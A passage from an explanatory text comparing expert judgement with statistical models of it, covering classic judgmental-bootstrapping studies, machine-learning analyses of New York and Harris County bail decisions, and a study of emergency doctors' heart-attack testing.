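Ashton and colleagues asked 13 experienced managers to forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, given the figures for one, two or three quarters. Each manager made 42 forecasts covering 14 years. Regression models of their forecasts had smaller errors than eleven of the managers and tied with one. The models reduced the average error by 6.4%, and their largest errors were 80% as large as the managers' largest. However, the researchers presented the years out of order and unlabelled, so the managers couldn't use what they knew about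 the economy at the time. A model trained on actual sales was more accurate than the models of the managers.

### Testing on the same cases, and a disputed result

In five of the eleven studies, the researchers tested each model on the same cases they had fitted it to. This is less serious than it would be for a model trained on outcomes, because a regression on judgements is not fitted to the outcomes and so cannot overfit them. But weights fitted to a few cases can be erratic, and the resulting errors may appear only on new cases.

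Goldberg's data give an idea of how much testing a model on the cases used to fit it overstates its accuracy. For 200 patients from one setting, all 29 models beat their psychologists when he fitted and tested them on the same patients. When he fitted the models to a third of the patients, or six for each score, and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 97% of the comparisons. With only three patients for each score, they did better in 62%. The studies of grades, advertising and bankruptcies had between eight and twelve cases for each cue, so testing on the same cases probably overstated their models' accuracy only a little.

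The bankruptcy result depended more on how the analyst prepared the data. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to identify the 30 of 60 companies that would go bankrupt within three years. On average the officers classified 44.4 companies correctly and the models of their judgements 43.3, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Libby concluded that the models had failed to improve on the officers, perhaps because the officers were highly skilled. Goldberg noticed that a few companies had extreme ratios, which can distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios to reduce this effect, 72% of the models beat their officers.

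Correcting for extreme ratios was legitimate, because an analyst can see them without knowing which companies failed. But Goldberg did so after learning that the first version of the model had done worse than the officers, and a bank with no outcome data would not have known that its model needed correcting. Neither version performed strongly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 companies correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

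### Production decisions

Studies of factories measured the quality of decisions more directly. Bowman (1963) fitted regressions to managers' past decisions about output and staffing at companies making ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. In three of the four cases, the managers would have done better by following their own average rule than by deciding afresh each time. Kunreuther (1969) built a two-cue model for an electronics firm, partly from managers' decisions and partly from their accounts of how they decided. He calculated that with this model the firm could have held 25% less stock while giving better service. Moskowitz (1974) gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none beat the model of their own decisions.

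If a manager always produces 10% too much, the error raises costs but does not affect a correlation, and a model of that manager would be just as wasteful. These results therefore suggest that the managers' average response to sales and stock levels was fairly good, and that much of the avoidable cost came from overreacting at some times and underreacting at others. Bowman's and Kunreuther's figures are calculations about past decisions, though, not results from firms that let a model set production. Some managers may also have a poor average rule. In a later simulation by Diehl and Sterman, participants ignored important information about supplies already on the way, and a model of their decisions would leave it out too.

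### How much the expert's weights contribute

In 1971 Dawes attributed the gains to models extracting valid principles that experts follow, but follow poorly. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build 10,000 models with random weights for each task. The only constraint was that each cue had to count in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades. Dawes also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and giving them equal weight.

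The table shows correlations with the correct answer, from Dawes's 1979 article. The last column is for regressions trained on outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
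| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as or better than the experts' weights in four of the five tasks, and equal weights beat the experts' weights in all five. Weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar rankings as long as every cue counts in the right direction. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. The correlation is higher when the cues tend to rise and fall together.

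Most of the benefit of replacing a judge with a model of her judgements may therefore come from applying any sensible formula consistently. The expert still contributes by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. A model trained on the overall ratings would probably have been useless.

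Equal weights can be much less accurate than a regression trained on outcomes, as they were in the diagnosis task, which had data on 861 patients. In the grades tasks, with 90 students and ten cues, there were too few cases to estimate the best weights reliably, and equal weights were more accurate.

### Broken legs and private information

A model can also miss a rare but decisive fact, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called a "broken leg" cue. Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse that is the favourite on its record but has broken a leg. Anyone at the track can see the injury, but a model without a cue for injuries still predicts that the horse will win. Armstrong says that no researcher has found this to be a serious problem in practice, and suggests that analysts override the model when something important changes that the model does not include.

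Most of the studies could not have shown whether experts can beat the model by noticing something it leaves out, such as a broken leg. Dawes noted in 1972 that comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas gave both the same recorded cues and left out anything a clinician could learn only by being present. On the other hand, people who watch a formula in use may give too much weight to its most visible failures. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's outcome-based formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who was more accurate overall.

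The model predicted less accurately than the judges in only one study in Armstrong's review, and in that study the judges had met the people they were judging. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman examined the ratings that 116 interviewers gave to 26,197 male conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers rated each man's chance of success from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with his disciplinary record over three years, including desertion and imprisonment. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with that record, compared with 0.216 for models based on six cues.

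Armstrong attributes the models' loss to a badly chosen cue. The interviewers gave higher ratings to independent men, but there is little reason to expect independence to prevent disciplinary trouble. This can only be part of the explanation, because the mistake affected the interviewers' own ratings too. It would shrink the models' advantage from being consistent, but they could do worse than the interviewers only if the interviewers also knew something useful that the six cues did not capture. This may well have been something they saw or heard in the interview. The difference is slight, but this study is by far the largest of the eleven.

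In his 1981 review, Camerer expected models to be slightly more accurate than the experts they were based on under most conditions. Armstrong points out that much of the review's evidence shows only that models predict experts' judgements closely, which does not make the models more accurate. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges' overall accuracy was fairly high and similar in laboratory and field studies, but its components differed. Whether a model outperforms its judge depends on those components, so a gain in the laboratory may not carry over to the field. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier syntheses did not properly correct for problems such as unreliable measurements, which may have distorted their conclusions about when models outperform experts.

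### A recent retest

Few researchers have repeated these comparisons with newer methods. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast the average high temperature in each month of the year for one US city, one city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. They then used ridge regression to fit a curve to each person's twelve forecasts for each city. This method, common in machine learning, keeps the weights small so that the curve follows less of the random variation in the forecasts.

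Among people who forecast unaided, the curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F, from about 16°F. The gain was largest for southern cities, and there was no clear gain for American ones. Averaging forecasts for neighbouring months, a much simpler method, worked about as well. The participants were not experts, and the researchers fitted and scored the curves on the same twelve months, so the study tests smoothing more than machine learning.

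The experiment also shows that smoothing leaves much of the error uncorrected. Half the participants could look up the temperatures of an American city of their choice before forecasting. Their average error was 3.4°F lower than the unaided group's, a gain more than four times as large as the one from smoothing. Someone who thinks January is the coldest month in Sydney needs to learn that the seasons are reversed there, because a curve fitted to their forecasts would be smoother but would still put the lowest temperatures around January.

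### When the expert relies on the wrong cues

Consistency helps only if the expert's rule correlates positively with the outcome. Suppose a judge's weighted sum has a correlation of −0.2 with the outcome, and her own judgements have a correlation of 0.75 with that sum. If her departures from it are pure noise, her judgements have a correlation of −0.15 with the outcome. A model of her judgements removes that noise and does worse, with a correlation of −0.2.

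More often, an expert combines good cues with a few bad ones. The model can then be more accurate overall than the expert while making the same mistake about certain people every time. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Suspiciousness had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults. Previous assaults and hostility did predict violence. A model of these psychiatrists would rate a suspicious patient as more dangerous than an otherwise identical patient who was not suspicious. A simple equation at least shows the weight on each cue, so an analyst with outcome data can find and correct the mistake, as Hughes's model made possible for the corn judges.

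Armstrong also points to experiments showing that academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the review system is unreliable. If each journal independently has an 80% chance of rejecting a surprising paper, an author who tries five journals has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. If all five used a model that gave the reviewers' most common decision, all five would reject the paper.

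## Court records: bail judges compared with models of their decisions

Most of the experts in the psychologists' studies worked from a list of cues and never met the people they were judging. A bail judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, so a model of her decisions could miss important information that she has. Researchers can use court records to check this on hundreds of thousands of real decisions. The best-known attempt is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, released as a working paper in 2017 and published in a journal the following year.

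### The bail decision

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She can release him outright, detain him, or set bail, a sum he must post to go free. The hearing does not decide guilt. Under New York law at the time, the judge was supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Most other places also asked judges to consider the risk of a new arrest. New York's judges thus had a stated goal, and the records show whether the people they released appeared in court.

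The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check, trained their models on four fifths of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 110,938. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The models used the current charge, the criminal record (including past failures to appear) and age, but not race. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so its figures for crime in New York mostly describe missed court dates.

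One model was trained on outcomes to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court. Its predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for the riskiest defendants. The 1% it rated riskiest had an average predicted risk of 62.6%, yet judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake, since they may have known the risk and accepted it because they considered jail so harmful.

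### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

To separate mistakes from leniency, the researchers compared judges. Cases go largely to whichever judge is on duty, and lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week saw defendants with similar records. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower in the next group and 22.3 points lower in the strictest.

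These differences also let the researchers work around selective labels. They began with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. A model then picked additional people from this group to detain, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Because everyone in the group had been released, the records show which of the people picked had failed to appear. The researchers could then compare the result with what the stricter judges achieved on a similar set of defendants.

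Only a third of the second group of judges' additional detentions came from the riskiest 12% of defendants. The rest were of lower-risk defendants, including some at low risk, while many high-risk defendants went free. If these judges had ranked defendants as the outcome-trained model did and only set a lower bar for detention, all the additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12%. A high tolerance for risk cannot explain this pattern, because a judge who tolerates risk should still detain the riskiest people first.

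The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at assessing defendants, since the model started from their choices. The people they released would then have been safer than people with the same records whom stricter judges released. To test this, the researchers trained a model on defendants released by the lenient judges and used it to predict how those released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have been better at assessing defendants.

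Letting the outcome-trained model make every decision is harder to assess, because it would release some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded cues. The published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), reports that on this assumption the model could achieve up to 24.7% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime. The working paper, whose figures are almost identical, also reports results under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. More than half of the reduction in crime and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained.

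### A model trained on the judges' decisions

The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using the same cues but no data on who failed to appear. This is judgmental bootstrapping with a more flexible method than regression. They again started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, and selected for detention those with the highest predicted chance of being jailed.

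The table compares ways of choosing whom to detain, starting from the most lenient judges' decisions. The figures for the judges and the two models come from the working paper. The figures for random choice follow from the lenient judges' release rate, because detaining 6.6 of every 82.9 released people at random would prevent about 8% of failures to appear.

| Who chooses the additional people to detain | Fall in failures to appear if detention rises by 6.6 points | Rise in detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
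|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.0% | 8.2 points |
| The second most lenient group of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model trained on judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model trained on failures to appear | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The judges' additional detentions were only slightly better than random. The model trained only on their decisions did clearly better. Kleinberg and colleagues say that it achieved roughly half the gain of the outcome-trained model. This fits the last column, where it reduces detention by 1.9 points out of a possible 3.8, but in the middle column it achieves only about a third of the possible gain.

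A model of the judges' decisions again led to better results than the decisions themselves in national records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Those records do not identify the judge, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

The gap between the two models comes largely from mistakes that the judges share. Judges treated low-risk defendants consistently, and the model of their decisions gave nearly all of these defendants a small chance of jail. Its predictions varied widely among the riskiest fifth of defendants. It gave some of them little chance of jail, and judges did release most of that group. The model could predict these releases from the recorded information, so they were not noise. A court that followed the model would go on releasing the same kinds of high-risk defendant.

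### Private information and the crowd effect

When a judge departs from the model's prediction, she must be responding to something missing from the model's data. Economists often assume this is useful private information. If so, judges should do better than a model that lacks it. Because they did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, were "a source of mis-prediction" and added noise.

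This conclusion goes further than the bail result, which shows only that the judges' departures from the model did more harm than good. The lens model equation shows that a judge with useful private information can still do worse than a model of her own decisions if she is inconsistent enough.

The model learned from many judges, so its advantage could also come from averaging out their disagreements, as a committee would, even if each judge's private information was valuable.

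To test this, the researchers trained a separate model on the decisions of each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. Such a model can smooth out a judge's departures from her own usual practice, but it cannot average different judges. When each model picked additional people to detain from the defendants lenient judges had released, it also chose better than the stricter judges had, so the crowd effect cannot be the whole explanation. But the researchers compared each model with groups of stricter judges, so the test doesn't show exactly how much any one judge would gain from following a model of herself.

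*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at departures from a judge's usual practice. It modelled how 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided whether to recommend release on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. The data covered 22,361 cases that had gone to an individual hearing. For each magistrate, the researchers generated a large set of small decision trees that all fitted the decisions about equally well, then looked for decisions that every tree failed to predict. The share of such decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

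The researchers read the hearing records and police statements for a sample of these cases and found an explanation for every departure. Some resulted from errors in the data or on forms, some from charges in other counties that the dataset left out, and some from details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. These departures were therefore not random changes of mind. The study had no outcome data to show whether considering those details improved the decisions, so it does not contradict the New York result. But it is a good reason not to treat everything a model fails to predict as noise.

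With those cases set aside, small decision trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions. A model that always predicted refusal would also usually be right, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers estimated that one pair would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. If a model were trained on both magistrates' records without data on who decided each case, its predictions for these young defendants would tend to follow whichever magistrate had heard more of them.

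The Harris County records also show how a model can learn a wrong rule from sensible decisions. Magistrates often granted a personal bond to people whom immigration authorities wanted to hold, because they expected those authorities to take custody. They sometimes did the same for people with pending felony charges. A model trained on these decisions would learn to treat an immigration hold or a pending felony charge as a reason for release. If the immigration authorities later dropped a hold, the model would still recommend release, even though the magistrate's reason no longer applied.

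### Judges with other goals

All these comparisons score judges on whether defendants came to court, but a judge might reasonably care about something else. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law sets a narrow goal. They contrast it with sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending would not show that a judge had decided badly. New York's judges may still have considered factors outside the law's goal for bail, and the researchers used the outcome-trained model to test several possibilities.

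Two other aims the judges may have had, preventing violence and not widening racial disparities, do not explain the model's advantage. When the model ranked defendants only by their risk of failing to appear, and released as many as the judges did, re-arrests fell by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery fell by 13.3%. Members of minority groups made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would jail, but the model kept almost all of its advantage when the researchers required it to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. A shortage of jail places does not explain the results either, since they hardly changed when the model had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period.

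The judges released many high-risk defendants without asking for any money, and 59.2% of the riskiest 1% of this group failed to appear. Misjudging a defendant's finances cannot explain these releases, though it might explain others, where a judge meant to jail the defendant but set bail that he could pay.

Goals that depend on unrecorded facts are harder to rule out, because the data contain nothing about defendants' jobs or families. Suppose a judge knows that a single mother is likely to miss a court date, but releases her because jail would separate her from her children. A study that counts only missed court dates would treat the release as a bad prediction, and a model of the judge's decisions would look better than the judge because it does not make such exceptions.

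The working paper offers indirect evidence on this point from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their goals would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak, because a judge might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame. Kleinberg and colleagues replaced the test in the published version.

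### Testing judges one at a time

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022; final version 2024) addresses the objection more directly. Rambachan points out that the earlier study pooled the judges, and so had to assume that they all had the same goals and equally good private information. He instead tests each judge separately to see whether any combination of goals and private information could justify her decisions. Without some restriction, there would always be such a combination, because a judge could have a different goal for every kind of defendant. He therefore assumes that only a few recorded facts, such as race and age, affect how much a judge minds jailing someone, and that everything else can matter only through its effect on risk.

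To see how the test works, suppose a judge sees 100 defendants of the same race and age group, all with fairly low predicted risk. She releases 60, and 12 of them fail to appear. The city's most lenient judges release 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. Even if all ten people they detained would also have failed to appear, the total would be only 28. Subtracting the first judge's 12 leaves at most 16 of the 40 people she detained, or 40%, who would have failed to appear. Suppose she also released some defendants of the same race and age group with longer records, and half of them failed to appear. She could then have done better by releasing more of the first group and fewer of the second, whatever she knew about these people and however much she dislikes jailing people of that race and age.

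Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 between them. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe the same analysis for a general audience in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic prediction mistakes. The result held whether the researchers let race alone, race and age, race and whether the charge was a felony, or none of these affect the judges' goals. The true share could be higher, because judges pass the test if their decisions could possibly be justified. The Jerusalem Post reports a figure of at least 32% from an analysis that also considers whether defendants could pay the bail that judges set. It adds that the average judge made mistakes on about 30% of defendants when race and age could affect the judge's goals.

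Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that this test could still mistake a judge's preferences for errors if an unrecorded family circumstance, such as being a single mother, makes a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail her. The test is much harder to dismiss than a simple comparison of judges with a model, but it depends on an assumption about what judges care about.

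The judges systematically underreacted to risk, treating defendants with very high and very low predicted risk too much alike. A model trained on their decisions can correct some of this underreaction. If a judge jails 20% of low-risk defendants and 40% of high-risk ones, a model that ranks people by their chance of being jailed will place every high-risk defendant above every low-risk one. But it cannot correct the judge's treatment of a type of high-risk defendant whom she jails no more often than low-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues found this mistake among the riskiest fifth of defendants.

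Rambachan also calculated the effect of replacing the judges who made these mistakes with an outcome-trained rule. He scored the results by a weighted average of failures to appear and detentions, and made the least favourable assumption the data allowed about people whose behaviour nobody had observed. Replacing the judges only in the very high-risk and very low-risk cases where they made mistakes did at least as well as leaving them in charge, and improved the score by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could either improve the score or lower it by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to each outcome. Automation is therefore more likely to help if judges make systematic mistakes in the cases it takes over. In other cases, their private information may be worth more than the rule's accuracy. Because the 25% loss is a worst case, the records leave open whether full automation would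 do harm.

### Irrelevant influences that a model can learn

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judging, distinguishes two reasons why judges predict badly. They respond to irrelevant signals, and they draw the wrong conclusions from relevant facts. A model trained on their decisions can learn the second kind of error, and it can also learn the first if its inputs reveal the irrelevant signals.

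In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict whom judges would jail from defendants' mug shots alone. The model accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that a defendant's appearance was one possible source of noise in these decisions. For a model given only charges and criminal records, appearance is largely noise and averages out. A model that is also given the photograph can learn which faces judges tend to jail and apply that preference to every defendant. This would make it better at predicting judges' decisions, but the decisions it made might well be worse.

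The order of cases can have a similar effect. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* discusses an anomaly in United States asylum courts, where judges were more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum to the one before, although the earlier case had no bearing on the merits of the next. A likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is due to end.

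Suppose judges grant asylum to 52% of a certain kind of applicant after a refusal and 48% after a grant. A model without data on the order of cases treats all these applicants alike. If the developer adds the previous ruling as an input, and the model gives the most common decision, it grants asylum to everyone who follows a refusal and refuses everyone who follows a grant. The model has turned a difference of four percentage points into a difference of 100. The article proposes a useful check for such problems. If a model can predict a judge's ruling before it has any facts about the case, the judge may have made up her mind too early.

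Leaving out a sensitive cue such as race does not always remove its influence. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of New York's judges to cases to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those who were never released. They found that differences in risk explained about a third of the gap in release rates, and that the rest came from judges treating white and Black defendants with the same risk differently. The method counts unequal treatment from any cause, so it doesn't show how much was due to prejudice. If the judges' unequal treatment comes from their use of recorded facts that differ between the groups, such as prior arrests, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce it even without race as a cue.

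### When a court starts using the model

These studies calculate gains from past cases, assuming that the court always follows the model's recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a trial of the model could establish its real effect. Judges may overrule a recommendation, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that people often do. The results would be better than calculated if judges overruled the model when they knew something important, but worse if they did so where their own judgement is worst. Past records can't show which would happen, because the judges in them were not responding to the model.

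New York's judges, however, already received a simple recommendation based on six questions, such as whether the defendant had a local address and whether he expected anyone to come to court to support him. The decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled therefore reflect any influence this checklist had, and some of their regularity may have come from it.

The law can also change, as it did in 2019 when New York revised the conditions under which judges can set bail. A model trained on outcomes from before the reform might still rank defendants fairly well by their risk of missing court, but a model trained on the judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 would keep recommending jail for the kinds of people judges jailed under the old rules.

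## Medical and child-welfare records: learning from diagnoses and referrals

Hospital records measure outcomes less directly than court records of whether a defendant turned up, because a stroke or heart attack is recorded only if the patient sought care and a doctor looked for the disease. A model that predicts diagnoses may therefore seem to be trained on outcomes when it is partly learning whom doctors choose to test.

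Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts strokes among emergency patients. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of heart disease, but also four with no obvious connection to strokes: an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. People with these entries in their records are people who go to the doctor and get tested, so if they have a stroke, it is more likely to be diagnosed.

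Suppose, for example, that 2% of frequent patients have a stroke, and so do 2% of people who rarely see a doctor. If doctors diagnose 90% of the strokes in the first group and 60% in the second, a model trained on diagnoses will predict a risk of 1.8% for the first group and 1.2% for the second. If the hospital then offers extra scans to anyone with a predicted risk above 1.5%, it will find more of the strokes among frequent patients but no more among the others. The next model will be trained on data with a wider gap, so a model can magnify an error as well as reproduce it.

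Testing can also differ by race. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. If doctors missed 10% of strokes in other patients and 20% in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses would rate Black patients' risk about 11% lower than that of equally ill patients of other races. Researchers can work around this problem for strokes, because they can often infer from later records that a patient had one, even if the first doctor missed it.

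### Who gets a test for a heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in a journal in 2022) is the most detailed study of such mistakes. It covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. At each visit, the doctor had to decide whether to test for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. In the definitive test, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. If she finds a blockage, she can open it with a metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise or after a drug that makes it work harder.

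Doctors may test too much because they earn money from testing, or they may misjudge who is at risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use a simple model to tell these explanations apart. If the test were perfect, a doctor should order it when

*b* > *c*ₜ / (*τ* − *c*ₛ)

where *b* is the chance of a blockage, *c*ₜ the cost of the test, *τ* the value of treating a blockage and *c*ₛ the cost of the treatment. With a test that costs $5,000, a treatment that costs $20,000 and a benefit worth $120,000, the threshold is 5%. A doctor who gains $2,000 from each test will act as if it cost $3,000, and so will test anyone with a risk above 3%. That is over-testing, but it gives her no reason to leave a patient with a 10% risk untested. She would do that only if she thought the risk was much lower. Finding over-testing and under-testing together therefore points to errors of judgement.

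To look for both, the researchers trained a model on about three quarters of the patients and used the rest to check it. The model combined 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. It predicted whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

Doctors tested patients at 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests were positive. Among the tenth of tested patients whom the model rated least at risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% among the tenth it rated most at risk. Testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which many health economists would consider reasonable. But the cost ranged from about $46,000 in the riskiest fifth of tested patients to more than $1.3 million in the least risky fifth. At a limit of $150,000 per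 year of life saved, the hospital should have dropped 62% of its tests.

The researchers did not have to guess at missing outcomes in this part of the study, because all the patients had the test. A positive result depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat, but unnecessary treatment would make testing look more productive than it was, so over-testing would be even more common than they estimated.

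### Patients nobody tested

Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the riskiest group. They might have had good reasons for not testing the rest, since they could observe things about the patients that were not in the model's data. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results. Doctors had found only 266 among all the patients in the same part of the data, so the predictions were implausibly high.

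Some of the doctors' private information came from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity that the main model did not use. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. Assuming that untested patients were like tested ones with the same recorded cues would have greatly exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

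Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among the untested patients in the 30 days after each visit. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test if the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so most of them did not need a test. But the rate was 8.3% among the 0.9% of these patients whom the model placed in its top two risk groups. If doctors had left this group untested because they knew the patients were safe, few of them would have come to harm.

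The doctors might still have recognised the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspects a blockage will normally order an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, even for a frail patient. The researchers therefore looked at high-risk patients who had not had one of these checks. The rate of serious events was 4.3% among those without an ECG and 6.6% among those without a troponin test. Both rates were lower than the rate among all high-risk untested patients, which suggests that doctors knew something useful about whom to treat. Both were also well above 2%, so doctors had missed many people at risk.

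The last piece of evidence comes from differences between hospital shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and patients could not choose their team. On average, more testing had no clear effect on patients' health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third (about 2.6 percentage points) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least.

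That effect looks too large. On a Monday evening, for example, the riskiest patients had a 16.8% chance of being tested in the shifts that tested least and only a 19.9% chance in those that tested most. For the effect to be that large, most of the additional tests would have had to save a life. In a second calculation, the differences between shifts were bigger, which makes the effect less implausible. But teams that ordered more tests may also have given better care in other ways. The researchers reply that better care should also have helped lower-risk patients, who did no better in those shifts. The finding that high-risk patients benefit from more testing is therefore more convincing than the estimate of how much they benefit.

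The amount of under-testing is also uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the hospital should have added tests equal to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number it did. In a national sample of 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, Mullainathan and Obermeyer judged 53% of tests wasteful and put under-testing at 18% or more of the number of tests done. Those records contain no ECGs or laboratory results, so the researchers could do less to rule out good reasons for not testing a patient.

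### What a model of the doctors would learn

If the hospital had trained a model on its doctors' decisions about whom to test, the model would have removed differences between shifts and between doctors. Whether it would also have found the patients the doctors overlooked depends on why they overlooked them.

To find out how complicated the doctors' reasoning was, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models that predicted positive tests from weighted sums of between zero and 1,500 cues. The model with 224 cues best predicted test results, but the one with only 49 best predicted whom the doctors would test. For those 49 cues, the doctors' decisions were broadly in line with how well each cue predicted a blockage. The additional information in the 224-cue model helped to predict test results but had no detectable influence on whom the doctors tested.

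A model trained on doctors' decisions could therefore not have learned to use the cues they neglected, which mattered a great deal. Of the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested, 74% were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-cue version understated most. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, especially chest pain, and a model trained on their decisions would do the same.

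The doctors' rule at this hospital was too simple, whereas in older research on experts and regression models, people often did worse than a simple formula because they departed from it for no good reason. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that modern methods and larger datasets may explain the difference, since the early psychologists could not have fitted a reliable formula with hundreds of cues. The pair's analysis of the doctors' reasoning is exploratory and covers only recorded facts, so a doctor whose decisions resemble a 49-cue formula may also be using many things that the records leave out.

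The study also shows how hard it is to find a training target free of human judgement. The hospital had at least four to choose from:

| Training target | Where human judgement enters | Patients with a recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a doctor ordered a test | The target is the doctor's own decision | Everyone |
| Whether a test led to treatment | A cardiologist decides whether to treat | Tested patients only |
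| Whether doctors diagnosed heart damage within 30 days | A doctor has to recognise the problem | Patients who return to the same hospital group |
| Whether the patient died within 30 days | Very little | Nearly everyone |

Death is the cleanest of these targets, but it is rare, has many causes and misses patients who survive with a damaged heart. The researchers combined several targets. They trained the main model on treatment after a test and also gave it predictions of later harm, learned from the much larger group of untested patients.

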